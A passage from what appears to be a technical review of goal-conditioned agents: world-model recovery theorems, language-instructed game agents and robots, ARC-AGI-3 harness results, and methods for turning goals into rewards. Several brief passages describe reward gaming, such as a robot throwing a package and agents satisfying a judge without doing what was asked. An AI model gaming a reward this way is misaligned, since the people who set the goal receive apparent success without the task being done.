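For example, if δ is 0.2 and the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. Meeting the definition depends only on how often the agent succeeds, so it applies to agents whether or not they plan.

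### Finding the model from the agent's choices

Richens and colleagues showed how to work out the environment's transition probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals and observing its first action. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 4 with probability P = 0.7. The agent must try this move ten times, returning to cell 3 in between, and can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

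- move right as its first action, and then reach cell 4 on at most k of the ten tries
- move left as its first action, and then reach cell 4 on more than k of the ten tries.

The agent can always return to cell 3 but can't influence the outcome of each attempt. Its only real decision is which alternative to aim for, and its first action shows which one it chose.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
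|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Left |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Left |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Right |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Right |

An optimal agent switches from left to right at k = 7, so an observer can estimate P as 7/10 without seeing any tries. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could range from 0.6 to 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state produces a complete world model.

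### How accurate the model has to be

The theorem says that the estimate differs from the true probability P by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, this is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. A depth of 51 allows 25 tries, because each try uses two conditions and the first action uses one more. An agent with a failure rate of 0.75 must have learnt P just as accurately if it can handle goals of depth 201. So an agent that often fails can still have an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

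The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01, the same optimal agent with a depth of 51 could be off by 0.02, twice the probability itself. It could treat a step that leads to a fall one time in a hundred as perfectly safe and still meet the definition. Richens and colleagues note that agents with a limited depth or a nonzero failure rate need not learn some unlikely transitions.

The result also depends on the goals taking more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the next state, even though its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. For such a goal, the agent needs to know at most which action is most likely to reach it. If every action in some state has the same chance of leading to the goal, the agent can choose any of them and be optimal, whether that chance is 1% or 99%.

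### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents without goals on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, then gave them either-or goals. They used a simplified version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The table gives the average error in these estimates over ten agents.

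| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More experience reduced the error much more than longer goals did. Agents with only 500 steps of experience had a poor idea of the environment, and asking them more questions could not improve it. The recovered model was more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals while falling, on average, at most 4% short of the best possible chance of success.

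Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's definition. The procedure still worked, which suggests that good average performance may be enough, at least in a small environment.

However, these agents already had explicit world models, since each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The experiment shows that planning with a learned model can work for new goals, and that an observer can recover such a model from the agent's actions alone. It doesn't test the theorem's more surprising implication, that an agent trained without a model would have one too.

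### What the theorem doesn't show

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a world model is encoded in the policy, but not how the agent uses it. The theorem requires only that the transition probabilities can be worked out from the agent's choices, so the agent may not store them as a separate table or network, and it may never plan. An exact forward-backward agent would meet this requirement, because the transition probabilities follow mathematically from its successor measures, but it acts without simulating any steps.

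The paper concludes that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that this removes a key motivation for training agents without a model. The theorem supports the claim that a general agent must learn how its environment works, but not that building an explicit model is the easier way to learn it. Training on many goals might teach the agent the same facts more efficiently and avoid the computation that planning requires.

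The theorem also has little bearing on agents that only reach target states, because reaching one target is a goal of depth 1, for which the bound is uninformative. Agents that follow temporal-logic formulas fit the theorem better, and Richens and colleagues suggest recovering models from them to help find the causes of their mistakes. A failed recovery wouldn't prove that an agent had no model, since it could have a good one and plan badly with it.

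### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. For agents that act partly at random, the failure rate must be below 0.5. Otherwise, an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives in every either-or goal, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The error bound is also looser than in the original theorem. For an agent with no failures and P = 0.5, the maximum error with 25 tries is about 0.18, up from 0.1.

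Cifuentes also found simpler goals for recovering the model of an agent that doesn't act at random. In the slippery corridor, the agent might have to choose between reaching cell 4 on three tries in a row and missing it on a single try. With P = 0.7, the chances are 0.34 and 0.30, so it chooses the three successes. If it needs four successes in a row, the chance falls to 0.24 and it chooses the single miss. These two choices show that P is between 0.68 and 0.72. The agent therefore needs to be good at far fewer kinds of goal for its model to be recoverable.

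The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls counterintuitive. It holds because these goals require very little skill. After its first action, the agent can move at random and will eventually make all the required tries. It needs to know the transition probabilities only to choose the better alternative at the start, and it may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has.

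Cifuentes points out two changes that could undermine the result. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of to the true states, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. In an environment where everything looks the same, for example, those probabilities would not affect its success. The theorem might also no longer hold if the agent had to balance success against speed, because moving at random is a good strategy only when time is unlimited. Nearly all the agents in earlier sections discount later rewards, which favours speed, so the theorem may not apply to them.

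## How well do agents follow new goals stated in ordinary language?

The methods described so far require a person to supply a target state, a reward function or a formula. Most people would rather tell a robot "put the cup on the shelf". To act on that sentence, the agent needs a goal-conditioned policy that takes the instruction as its goal.

### From a sentence to a policy

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) describes a common approach in which an encoder converts the instruction into a list of numbers and another network does the same for what the agent sees. The policy network then uses both lists to choose an action.

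An agent can learn to follow instructions through reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the designer pairs each instruction with a program that rewards the agent when it has carried out the instruction. In imitation learning, each instruction comes with a demonstration, and the agent learns to copy the demonstrator's actions.

Many researchers use a simulator to generate instructions from a template such as "Find a pillow". An agent that learns language only from templates has no basis for connecting "cushion" with "pillow" if "cushion" never appeared in training, because the numbers that represent the new word are arbitrary.

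A pretrained language model can help connect unfamiliar instructions to familiar ones. By learning to predict words in large amounts of text, it has come to encode words and sentences that people use in similar ways as similar numbers. If "find a cushion" and "find a pillow" have nearly the same encoding, the policy will do nearly the same thing for both. But this only helps if the policy can already do the task. A robot that has never folded anything won't be able to follow the instruction "fold the towel", even if the model encodes it well.

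### New wording for familiar tasks

Both language projects that Kirk and colleagues praised tested this use of pretraining. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, trained agents in a simulated room using only template commands. They used BERT, a language model pretrained on text, as the encoder and kept its weights fixed because further training would have fitted them too closely to the templates.

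In the finding task, the room held two objects and the agent had to lift the one named. In the putting task, it had to put one of three objects on a bed or a tray. The researchers then replaced the nouns with synonyms, and separately tried instructions typed by people. For the putting task, the typed instructions contained 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates, and some had spelling mistakes or named the wrong object. The table gives success rates. For putting, the synonym figures are for instructions with both nouns replaced.

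| Task and agent | Template commands | Synonyms | People's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding: random choice | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Finding: no pretraining | 91% | 58% | 61% |
| Finding: BERT | 93% | 77% | 76% |
| Finding: human players | – | – | 75% |
| Putting: random choice | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Putting: no pretraining | 99% | 3% | 36% |
| Putting: BERT, trained with typing errors | 98% | 70% | 70% |
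| Putting: human players | – | – | 69% |

Practising with typing errors also helped. The last BERT agent practised on templates in which each character had a 1% chance of being replaced by one from a neighbouring key. Without these errors, its success rate on people's instructions for putting was 43%, while an agent that practised with them but had no pretraining reached 56%. The benefit of pretraining was much clearer with synonyms, where no agent without it did better than chance on the putting task.

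The human players, who had to follow other people's instructions, did no better than the best agents. Only five people took part, so the estimate is rough, but Hill and colleagues found that the players failed because some instructions were ambiguous, such as "Put a toy on the bed" when any of the objects could be a toy. The people who wrote the instructions had seen a room with only one movable object, so they didn't need to distinguish it from others.

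Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, worked with a simulated robot arm and faced a different problem. An algorithm can relabel a recording with its last image as the target state, but it can't produce a sentence that way, so a person has to watch the recording and write one. They reduced this work as follows:

1. People operated the arm and played freely with the objects on a table.
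2. The algorithm cut the recordings into short stretches and used the last image of each as a target image.
3. For less than 1% of the data, people wrote an instruction that would take the arm from the first image to the last.
4. One policy trained on both kinds of goal, with separate encoders that turned images and sentences into the same kind of task vector.
5. In the tests, the policy received only sentences.

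The next table compares this policy with one that trained on target images alone and received images in the tests.

| Goal format in the test | 18 single tasks | 925 sequences of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Target image | 66% | 53% |
| Language | 69% | 52% |
| Language, with a pretrained encoder | 74% | 62% |

Here the person could state goals in ordinary language, the more convenient format, without any loss of performance, contrary to a simple trade-off between convenience and performance. However, the algorithm still learnt mostly from target images, which were easier to learn from. The small set of written instructions mainly connected sentences to behaviour that the policy had learnt from those images.

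Lynch and Sermanet then tried about 15,000 instructions containing synonyms that were absent from training. The pretrained encoder raised the success rate from 38% to 60% on these, and from 28% to 56% on instructions in 16 other languages. The arm was performing the same fixed set of behaviours in response to more sentences, and Lynch and Sermanet stress that these tests did not involve new kinds of task.

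The 28% is surprising, because the agent without pretraining had never seen any of the words in those languages, and random actions never succeeded. The arrangement of the objects may have made some tasks more likely than others, so that the agent could sometimes do the right thing without understanding the request. Later robot models relied on such clues too.

### Four kinds of novelty

An instruction can be new in several ways, and success with one kind is weak evidence of success with the others. Suppose a robot has trained on "put the cup on the tray" and "open the drawer".

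| What is new | Example | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing | "Set the mug down on the tray" | An encoder that treats the two sentences alike |
| Object | "Put the stapler on the tray" | To recognise a stapler and adapt its grip |
| Combination | "Put the cup in the drawer" | To join movements it has learnt separately |
| Skill | "Fold the cloth" | Movements it has never practised |

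Pretraining on text helps an agent understand new phrasings, and pretraining on captioned pictures helps a robot recognise objects. Neither kind of data contains motor commands, so the robot has to learn how to move from another source. Instructions that combine familiar elements in new ways require what Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, while instructions that call for a new skill usually require extrapolation.

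Tests in an unfamiliar home or game add another difficulty because the agent must carry out even familiar instructions among unfamiliar objects, and sometimes under different rules.

### Unfamiliar games

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional video games. It sees the screen as a human player would and sends keyboard and mouse commands. The agent is a version of Gemini, Google's large language model, trained further on recordings of people playing and then by reinforcement learning.

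Without extra training, Gemini could read the instructions but rarely carry them out. Even after considerable work on the prompts, a small version succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in ten training environments, and a larger one on 7.0%. SIMA 2, the trained version, succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players.

Pretraining let the agent accept new phrasings. When it was told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its training in the games used only English, and it understood an axe emoji and a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often the agent would misunderstand such requests.

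For a harder test, the team used two games that were not part of the agent's training. In Minecraft, it gave the agent 50 kinds of task, such as mining coal or fighting a zombie, each from 15 starting points. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 kinds, while SIMA 1 completed tasks of only two. SIMA 2's success rate may be below 52%, because it may have failed many attempts within those 26 kinds. Gemini had also probably learnt a good deal about Minecraft from the internet.

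The other game, a Viking survival game called ASKA, became available only in June 2024, so Gemini was less likely to have been trained on material about it. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games. People who had played video games before, but not these two, succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team suggests that the agent is approaching the level of a first-time player, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People often ran out of time, whereas the agent tended to explore badly. People also learnt the games within two or three tasks.

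ASKA looks different from the training games but requires many of the same skills, including gathering materials, building and fighting, so the test mostly measures whether the agent can apply familiar skills to new objects and in new combinations. The agent struggled with ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu and learnt to use it only after practising in the game. The team thinks it may be unreasonable to expect an agent to handle new objects or game mechanics without such practice.

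### Unfamiliar homes and tasks

In robotics, the corresponding systems are vision-language-action models. These usually start from a model pretrained on images and text, then learn from demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Researchers often test these models in the same places where they trained them. *π0.5* (2025) reports experiments only in places absent from training. The robots do multi-stage household tasks in mock homes, for controlled comparisons, and in three real homes, for the most realistic test. This strictly tests whether a robot can do familiar kinds of chores in a new kitchen or bedroom, but not whether it can do a new kind of chore.

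*π0.7* (2026) tests a later model on new tasks as well. The robots often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from training, and 60% to 80% of the time on unseen ones. The second range also includes tasks that were new only to the particular robot, so it mixes new goals with new robot bodies. Even so, the robots did far better than Kirk and colleagues would have expected if every unseen task had required extrapolation, in which case they would have predicted failure.

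The paper attributes the model's success to recombining skills, and considers the objection that the resulting behaviours are not truly new. It argues that this makes little practical difference, since either way the user can ask for a task without collecting new demonstrations. That is fair for the tasks that worked, but the distinction between recombined and new behaviours still helps predict which requests will fail. A robot that can open drawers and carry cups has a reasonable chance of putting a cup in a drawer, but no combination of those movements will tie a shoelace.

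### Does the robot use the instruction?

A robot can carry out an instruction correctly while ignoring what it says. For example, suppose four tasks are possible in a kitchen, but 90% of the recordings show a robot putting a cup in the sink. A policy that always puts the cup in the sink will succeed 90% of the time if the test has the same mix of tasks as the recordings, but only 25% of the time if the test includes each task equally often.

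*LangForce* (2026) tested whether a vision-language-action model needs instructions by training one with them hidden. On 24 simulated tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that received the instructions. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that a picture was usually enough to identify the task.

A more demanding test keeps the scene the same and changes the request. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind, with instructions that the robot could carry out but that differ from the usual ones for the scene. The models often repeated the behaviour they had learnt for the scene, or picked up objects they had often handled in training, whatever the instruction.

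Models can also attach the wrong meaning to a word. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the training data for a coffee-making task linked the word "red" with moving down, because the red object was always at the bottom. When the researchers put the red object at the top, "red" could still make the robot move down. In other cases, the robot ignored the colour and took the object at the top. The words and positions were familiar, so these are failures on new combinations of them.

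One remedy is to train on several instructions for the same scene, so that the model can no longer infer the task from the image alone. *CAST* (2025) does this with counterfactual labels, which describe other things the robot could have done. A standard model trained without them largely ignored language. It could still "move between the rows of chairs", because avoiding collisions was enough, but it did poorly when it had to find a particular object. In manipulation tasks with distracting objects on the table, the model trained with counterfactual labels succeeded twice as often.

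The results on unseen tasks in *π0.7* are some evidence that its model uses language, because a robot that ignored instructions would usually fail such a task unless the scene made it obvious what to do. But a high score in familiar scenes is weak evidence of instruction following unless the researchers also change the request while keeping the scene the same.

### Giving a language model a goal it must work out

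Large language models can also act as agents without a robot, by writing commands to a computer program or game. The user states the goal in a prompt, and the model will attempt almost any goal that fits in one. However, it may not be able to do the task, as tests of the untuned Gemini models showed.

The *ARC-AGI-3* benchmark (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is an extreme case because it gives the agent almost no information about its goal. It is a collection of puzzle games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares. The agent learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and that "Your goal is to win", but it has to discover the rules and what counts as winning by pressing a few keys or selecting squares. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learnt.

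The foundation designed the games to differ from one another and from existing video games, and players need no language or cultural knowledge. It scores models on private games that are deliberately unlike the 25 public ones. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two people completed without training.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes, including exploratory ones. For each completed level, the benchmark divides a human baseline by the agent's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% for that level and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap on the score prevents one very fast solution from making up for unfinished levels.

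When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes observations and actions between the model and the game and determines what the model can remember.

The Standard harness gives models from every company the same simple interface. With it, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed for that model. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The table shows Astra's results at several reasoning settings.

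| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness made more difference than changing the reasoning effort. The agent needs memory here, as it did in the corridor with a hidden goal, because an agent that forgets why it made a move has to work out the game again.

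OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation got too long. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

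The two harnesses measure different things, so comparing scores across them is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

Better memory is different from help with a particular game. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The Provider Adapter's features are general, and Astra's score with them comes from the private games.

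By the benchmark's measure, Astra can work out unfamiliar goals efficiently. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Scores alone can't rule out that a developer prepared a model by training it on many similar games, which ARC Prize believes happened with the benchmark's two earlier versions. ARC Prize also notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

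### What a sentence leaves out

In these games, the agent can work out what the prompt leaves out because the level ends when it meets the winning condition. A robot asked to tidy a room gets no such signal from the room that it has guessed correctly where the books belong, or that it was supposed to leave the papers on the desk alone.

Ordinary language lets the person and the agent resolve problems by talking, which a target image or a reward function does not. SIMA 2 can ask a question when a request is ambiguous, and Lynch and Sermanet showed a person typing directions to help a robot arm that had got stuck. This requires some of the effort that a short instruction saved the person, and it works only if the agent detects that it lacks information or the person is watching.

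The lack of a built-in test of success is a bigger problem for the learning algorithm. For their two tasks, Hill and colleagues could write programs to check whether the agent had lifted the right object or put it in the right place. The SIMA Team used a wider range of instructions and needed three kinds of check. In research environments, a program could read the positions of objects directly. In commercial games, it usually had to look for text on the screen, such as a message that the player had collected wood. For tasks that left no such sign, people judged recordings, and the team collected five ratings of each because raters sometimes disagreed.

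To reduce the credit that automatic checks gave for accidental success, the team began to require that the text stay on the screen for several seconds. On some tasks, it also limited what the agent could do after finishing, to test whether the agent recognised that it was done.

Imitation learning needs no test of success during training, but it requires demonstrations and doesn't measure whether the agent's own attempts are improving. When the SIMA Team trained its agent by reinforcement learning, it used only tasks that came with a program to verify the result. A person could therefore state a goal in a sentence, but someone still had to write a separate reward for the algorithm.

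Language models can help turn a goal stated in ordinary language into a reward that an algorithm can optimise, either by writing the reward program or by judging the agent's behaviour themselves. However, an agent may learn to satisfy the judge without doing what the person asked.

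## Can a goal that is easy to state be translated into a reward that is easy to optimise?

A person can ask a humanoid robot in one sentence to push a package gently to a marked spot, but a learning algorithm needs a numerical reward for every step. Many researchers therefore try to translate the person's goal into a reward function. If the translation were perfect, the trade-off that Kirk and colleagues suspected would no longer matter. But the agent optimises the translated reward, including any mistakes in it. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave an existing translation method a similar instruction, and the simulated robot learnt to throw the package.

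They define the best translation by the behaviour it leads to. It is the reward function R that maximises

S(L(E, R), I),

where I is the instruction, E is the environment, L(E, R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces, and S scores how well that policy follows the instruction. By this definition, a reward that closely matches the wording is still a bad translation if the agent can't learn from it. Somebody also has to supply S, and the methods differ mainly in where it comes from. Roy concludes that no single method of specifying rewards suits every application.

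### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from recordings of someone doing a task to a reward function that would explain them. Many reward functions fit the same recordings, so the algorithm needs a rule for choosing between them. The maximum-entropy approach picks the least committal reward that still explains what the demonstrator did. It assumes that

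chance of taking a path = eᴿ / Z,

where R is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of eᴿ over all possible paths. If three paths have total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the demonstrator takes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded paths as likely as possible.

Kirk and colleagues note that a learned reward has to generalise twice. The reward must be right in situations the recordings don't cover, and the policy trained on it must also work there. If every recording in the corridor runs from cell 3 to cell 5, the algorithm can fit them with a reward that is high in cells 3, 4 and 5 and equally low in cells 1 and 2. An agent that starts in cell 1 then gets no guidance until it happens to reach cell 3.

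Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, found this problem in several maximum-entropy methods and proposed an alternative that judges a reward by the policy it produces. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The agent practises with the current reward and updates its policy.
2. The algorithm compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's in the recorded states.
3. It calculates how a small change in the reward would have altered the policy update, then changes the reward so that the agent's actions move closer to the demonstrator's.

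Because the agent explores while it practises, the reward has to be useful in states that the demonstrator never visited. In a simple test, researchers provided four demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a plane. The older methods mostly rewarded states along those four paths, while BC-IRL learnt a reward that rose towards the centre from every direction. When new agents trained on these rewards from unfamiliar starting points, their final squared distance from the goal averaged 0.04 with BC-IRL and between 0.36 and 1.60 with the older methods. One of the older methods, AIRL, reached 0.08 with three times as much training. Its reward was highest near the centre but gave agents little help in getting there.

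Szot and colleagues then used a simulated robot arm that had to reach points in the air. The 100 demonstrations covered goals in a cube with 20-centimetre sides, and the tests used larger cubes. The table gives success rates.

| What the researchers kept | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward, with a new policy | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL reward, with a new policy | 96% | 94% | 34% |
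| BC-IRL policy | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL policy | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| Policy that copies the demonstrator | 86% | 56% | 35% |

The largest cube has about 21 times the volume of the original, so most of its goals required extrapolation. BC-IRL's reward extrapolated much better than its policy did. However, the new policies were trained in the larger cubes, while the old ones received no further training. The experiment therefore shows that a reward can generalise well enough to retrain an agent, but not that retraining is unnecessary. Reaching is also an easy case, because a reward based on distance works everywhere.

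### Learning a reward from preferences

People who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to say which of two attempts is better. A reward model can learn from such comparisons by assuming that

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))),

where R(A) and R(B) are the model's scores for the two attempts. If A scores one point more than B, a person should prefer it 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made.

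Only the difference between two scores matters, so the scores have no fixed zero. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that if this kind of reward model gives a language model's answer a score of −14.5, that score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The model also gives no reason for the score.

The choices don't reveal people's reasons either. Suppose the preferred answers in a dataset are usually both more accurate and longer. A model that rewards length will fit the data nearly as well as one that rewards accuracy, but it will score a short, accurate answer too low. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three preference-trained reward models could rank answers by criteria that differed from those behind their training data. The models ranked 63% to 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.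 Someone who wants different criteria usually has to collect new comparisons and retrain the model.

### Asking a language model to write the reward

A large language model can also write a reward function as program code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced a method for doing this with GPT-4:

1. The model receives a description of the task and the source code of the simulator, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
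2. A separate agent trains on each one that runs.
3. A fitness function, which the researchers supply, scores the trained agents.
4. The model receives the best reward function, with figures showing how each of its parts and the fitness score changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The researchers ran five rounds of 16 reward functions and repeated the whole search five times for each task. That makes 400 reward functions per task, most of which needed their own training run. Writing many at once protects against programming errors. Even if each function had an independent 50% chance of failing to run, the chance of all 16 in a round failing would be one in 65,536.

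Eureka's rewards did at least as well as rewards written by experts on all nine simulated robot tasks in one collection and on 15 of 20 in another, which required two robot hands. That is 83% of the 29 tasks. The paper's abstract gives 83% as the share of tasks on which Eureka *outperformed* the experts, so that figure apparently includes ties. The experts had an advantage because the training settings had been tuned for their rewards, but Eureka chose its rewards using the same fitness scores that were used in the comparison.

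Many of Eureka's best rewards had little in common with the human ones. Eureka also improved on the human rewards it was given as a starting point, even poor ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. When the model received only the fitness scores, without the detailed training figures, average performance on the first collection fell by 28.6%.

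Eureka starts with a fitness function that already defines success and turns it into a reward that is easier to learn from. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls it a serious limitation that Eureka can't define good performance for itself. For goals without a fitness function, Ma and colleagues let a person watch the agent and describe what to change. They taught a humanoid to run this way. It ran a little more slowly than one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward, but most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

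The search also wastes some training runs. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found that some of the reward functions Eureka wrote in a single round differed only in their variable names. *RF-Agent* (2026) replaces Eureka's search with a tree search. Booth and colleagues found that a reward can work under one algorithm and fail under another. Eureka tests its rewards under one algorithm, so a designer who changes the algorithm may have to search again.

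### Checking behaviour as well as success

The fitness score for moving a package is the same whether the robot pushes or throws it. Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent (RDA) therefore uses a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to assess how the trained agents behave. RDA first splits the instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind the package and placing both hands on it. After each round of training, it uses videos of each agent to score every subtask and describe what went wrong, then rewrites the subtasks and the reward code.

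In one round, the humanoid leant on the package with its torso instead of using its hands. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right hand 0, the robot now earns nothing for moving the package, whereas averaging the scores would still have earned it 45% of the reward.

The table compares RDA with Eureka and with the detailed rewards that came with each benchmark. Success means the agent passed the benchmark's own test. Alignment is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the behaviour followed the instruction.

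| Method | 12 tabletop tasks: success | Alignment | 4 humanoid tasks: success | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written reward | 74% | 0.68 | 8% | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | Slightly above RDA | 0.47 |
| RDA | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |

On the package task, RDA's agent already reached the target every time with an alignment of only 0.30. Three or four more rounds raised the alignment to 0.68 without changing the success rate, so the success rate alone would have given no reason to continue the search.

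GPT-4.1 gave the alignment scores and GPT-5 guided RDA's search, so any errors the two models share could make RDA's advantage look larger than it is. The comparison includes no human ratings. RDA also failed in a basketball task, where the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it, and better observation didn't fix the problem. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the policy information about which subtask it is on, much as a reward machine would.

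### Vision-language models as scorers

A vision-language model can also provide the reward directly, without any code. The person only has to write a sentence describing the goal. In the simplest version, one network turns that sentence into a list of numbers, another does the same for an image or video of the agent, and the reward is the similarity of the two lists. Edwards and colleagues trained similar networks to match spoken commands to pictures of a maze, but a vision-language model has already learnt from captioned pictures and needs no training for the task.

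Lee and colleagues consider these rewards too coarse for controlling a robot's individual movements, because different failures can get similar scores. For example, a picture of the package at its target doesn't show how it got there. Other systems use the model to choose the better of two attempts and train a reward model on its choices. This replaces the human judges, but Lee and colleagues say the resulting feedback is often sparse.

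Scoring every step with a vision-language model is also slow. Each tabletop agent in their tests trained for 50 million steps. If the model took a hundredth of a second to score each step, scoring one training run would take nearly six days. A reward written as code takes almost no time to compute, and RDA uses the model only for a few videos after each run.

Watching those videos accounted for most of RDA's advantage. On two tasks, adding visual analysis to a version of Eureka that reused its best earlier agent raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 55% to 83%. This suggests a vision-language model is more useful for finding mistakes in a reward than for calculating it, although the researchers did not compare RDA with a direct scorer. The model can still misjudge a video if, for example, a gripper is between the camera and a cup, because the robot may seem to be holding the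 cup when it isn't.

### From a sentence to a task vector

A reward-general agent makes translation much faster because it doesn't have to train on each new reward. Meta Motivo takes about 12 seconds per reward function, so in 80 minutes it could try 400 that a language model had written. The person could then correct the sentence that states the goal instead of the code. However, the agent would also add its own errors, since it got less reward than specialised agents did.

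*RL Zero* (Sikchi et al., 2024) turns a sentence describing a behaviour into a policy without anyone writing a reward. A video model generates a clip of the behaviour, and the system matches each frame to the most similar observation in the agent's recordings. It then uses these matches to calculate a task vector for a policy that should visit similar states. A humanoid agent such as BFM-Zero could take language prompts in the same way.

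Errors can enter at every stage. The video may show the wrong behaviour, the recordings may contain nothing like it, and the task vector may lose important detail. Suppose the sentence is "walk to the right-hand end", and the video shows the corridor agent in cells 3, 4 and 5. If the system averages B over the three frames, as Meta Motivo does with stretches of human motion, the task vector is (0, 0, 1.67, 1.67, 1.67). The agent can then get as much reward by staying in cell 3 as by walking to cell 5, because the average doesn't record the order of the frames. Using only the last frame would give the vector B(5) and send the agent to the right place, but a single frame would not work for "walk up and down".

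### Checkable answers and written criteria

Developers face the same choice when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and something has to score the answer. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. These rewards are precise and easy to compute, but most requests, such as explaining a diagnosis kindly, have no answer that a program can check.

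Even where a correct answer exists, a rule-based checker may fail to recognise it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a checker that accepts "3 hours" but rejects "180 minutes". *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) replaces the fixed rules with a model that compares the answer with a reference and outputs 1 or 0. The model accepts more ways of writing the same answer, but somebody still has to supply the reference.

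Criteria written in ordinary language cover many more goals. A rubric is a list of such criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and another language model acts as the judge that decides whether an answer meets them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward as a weighted sum,

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

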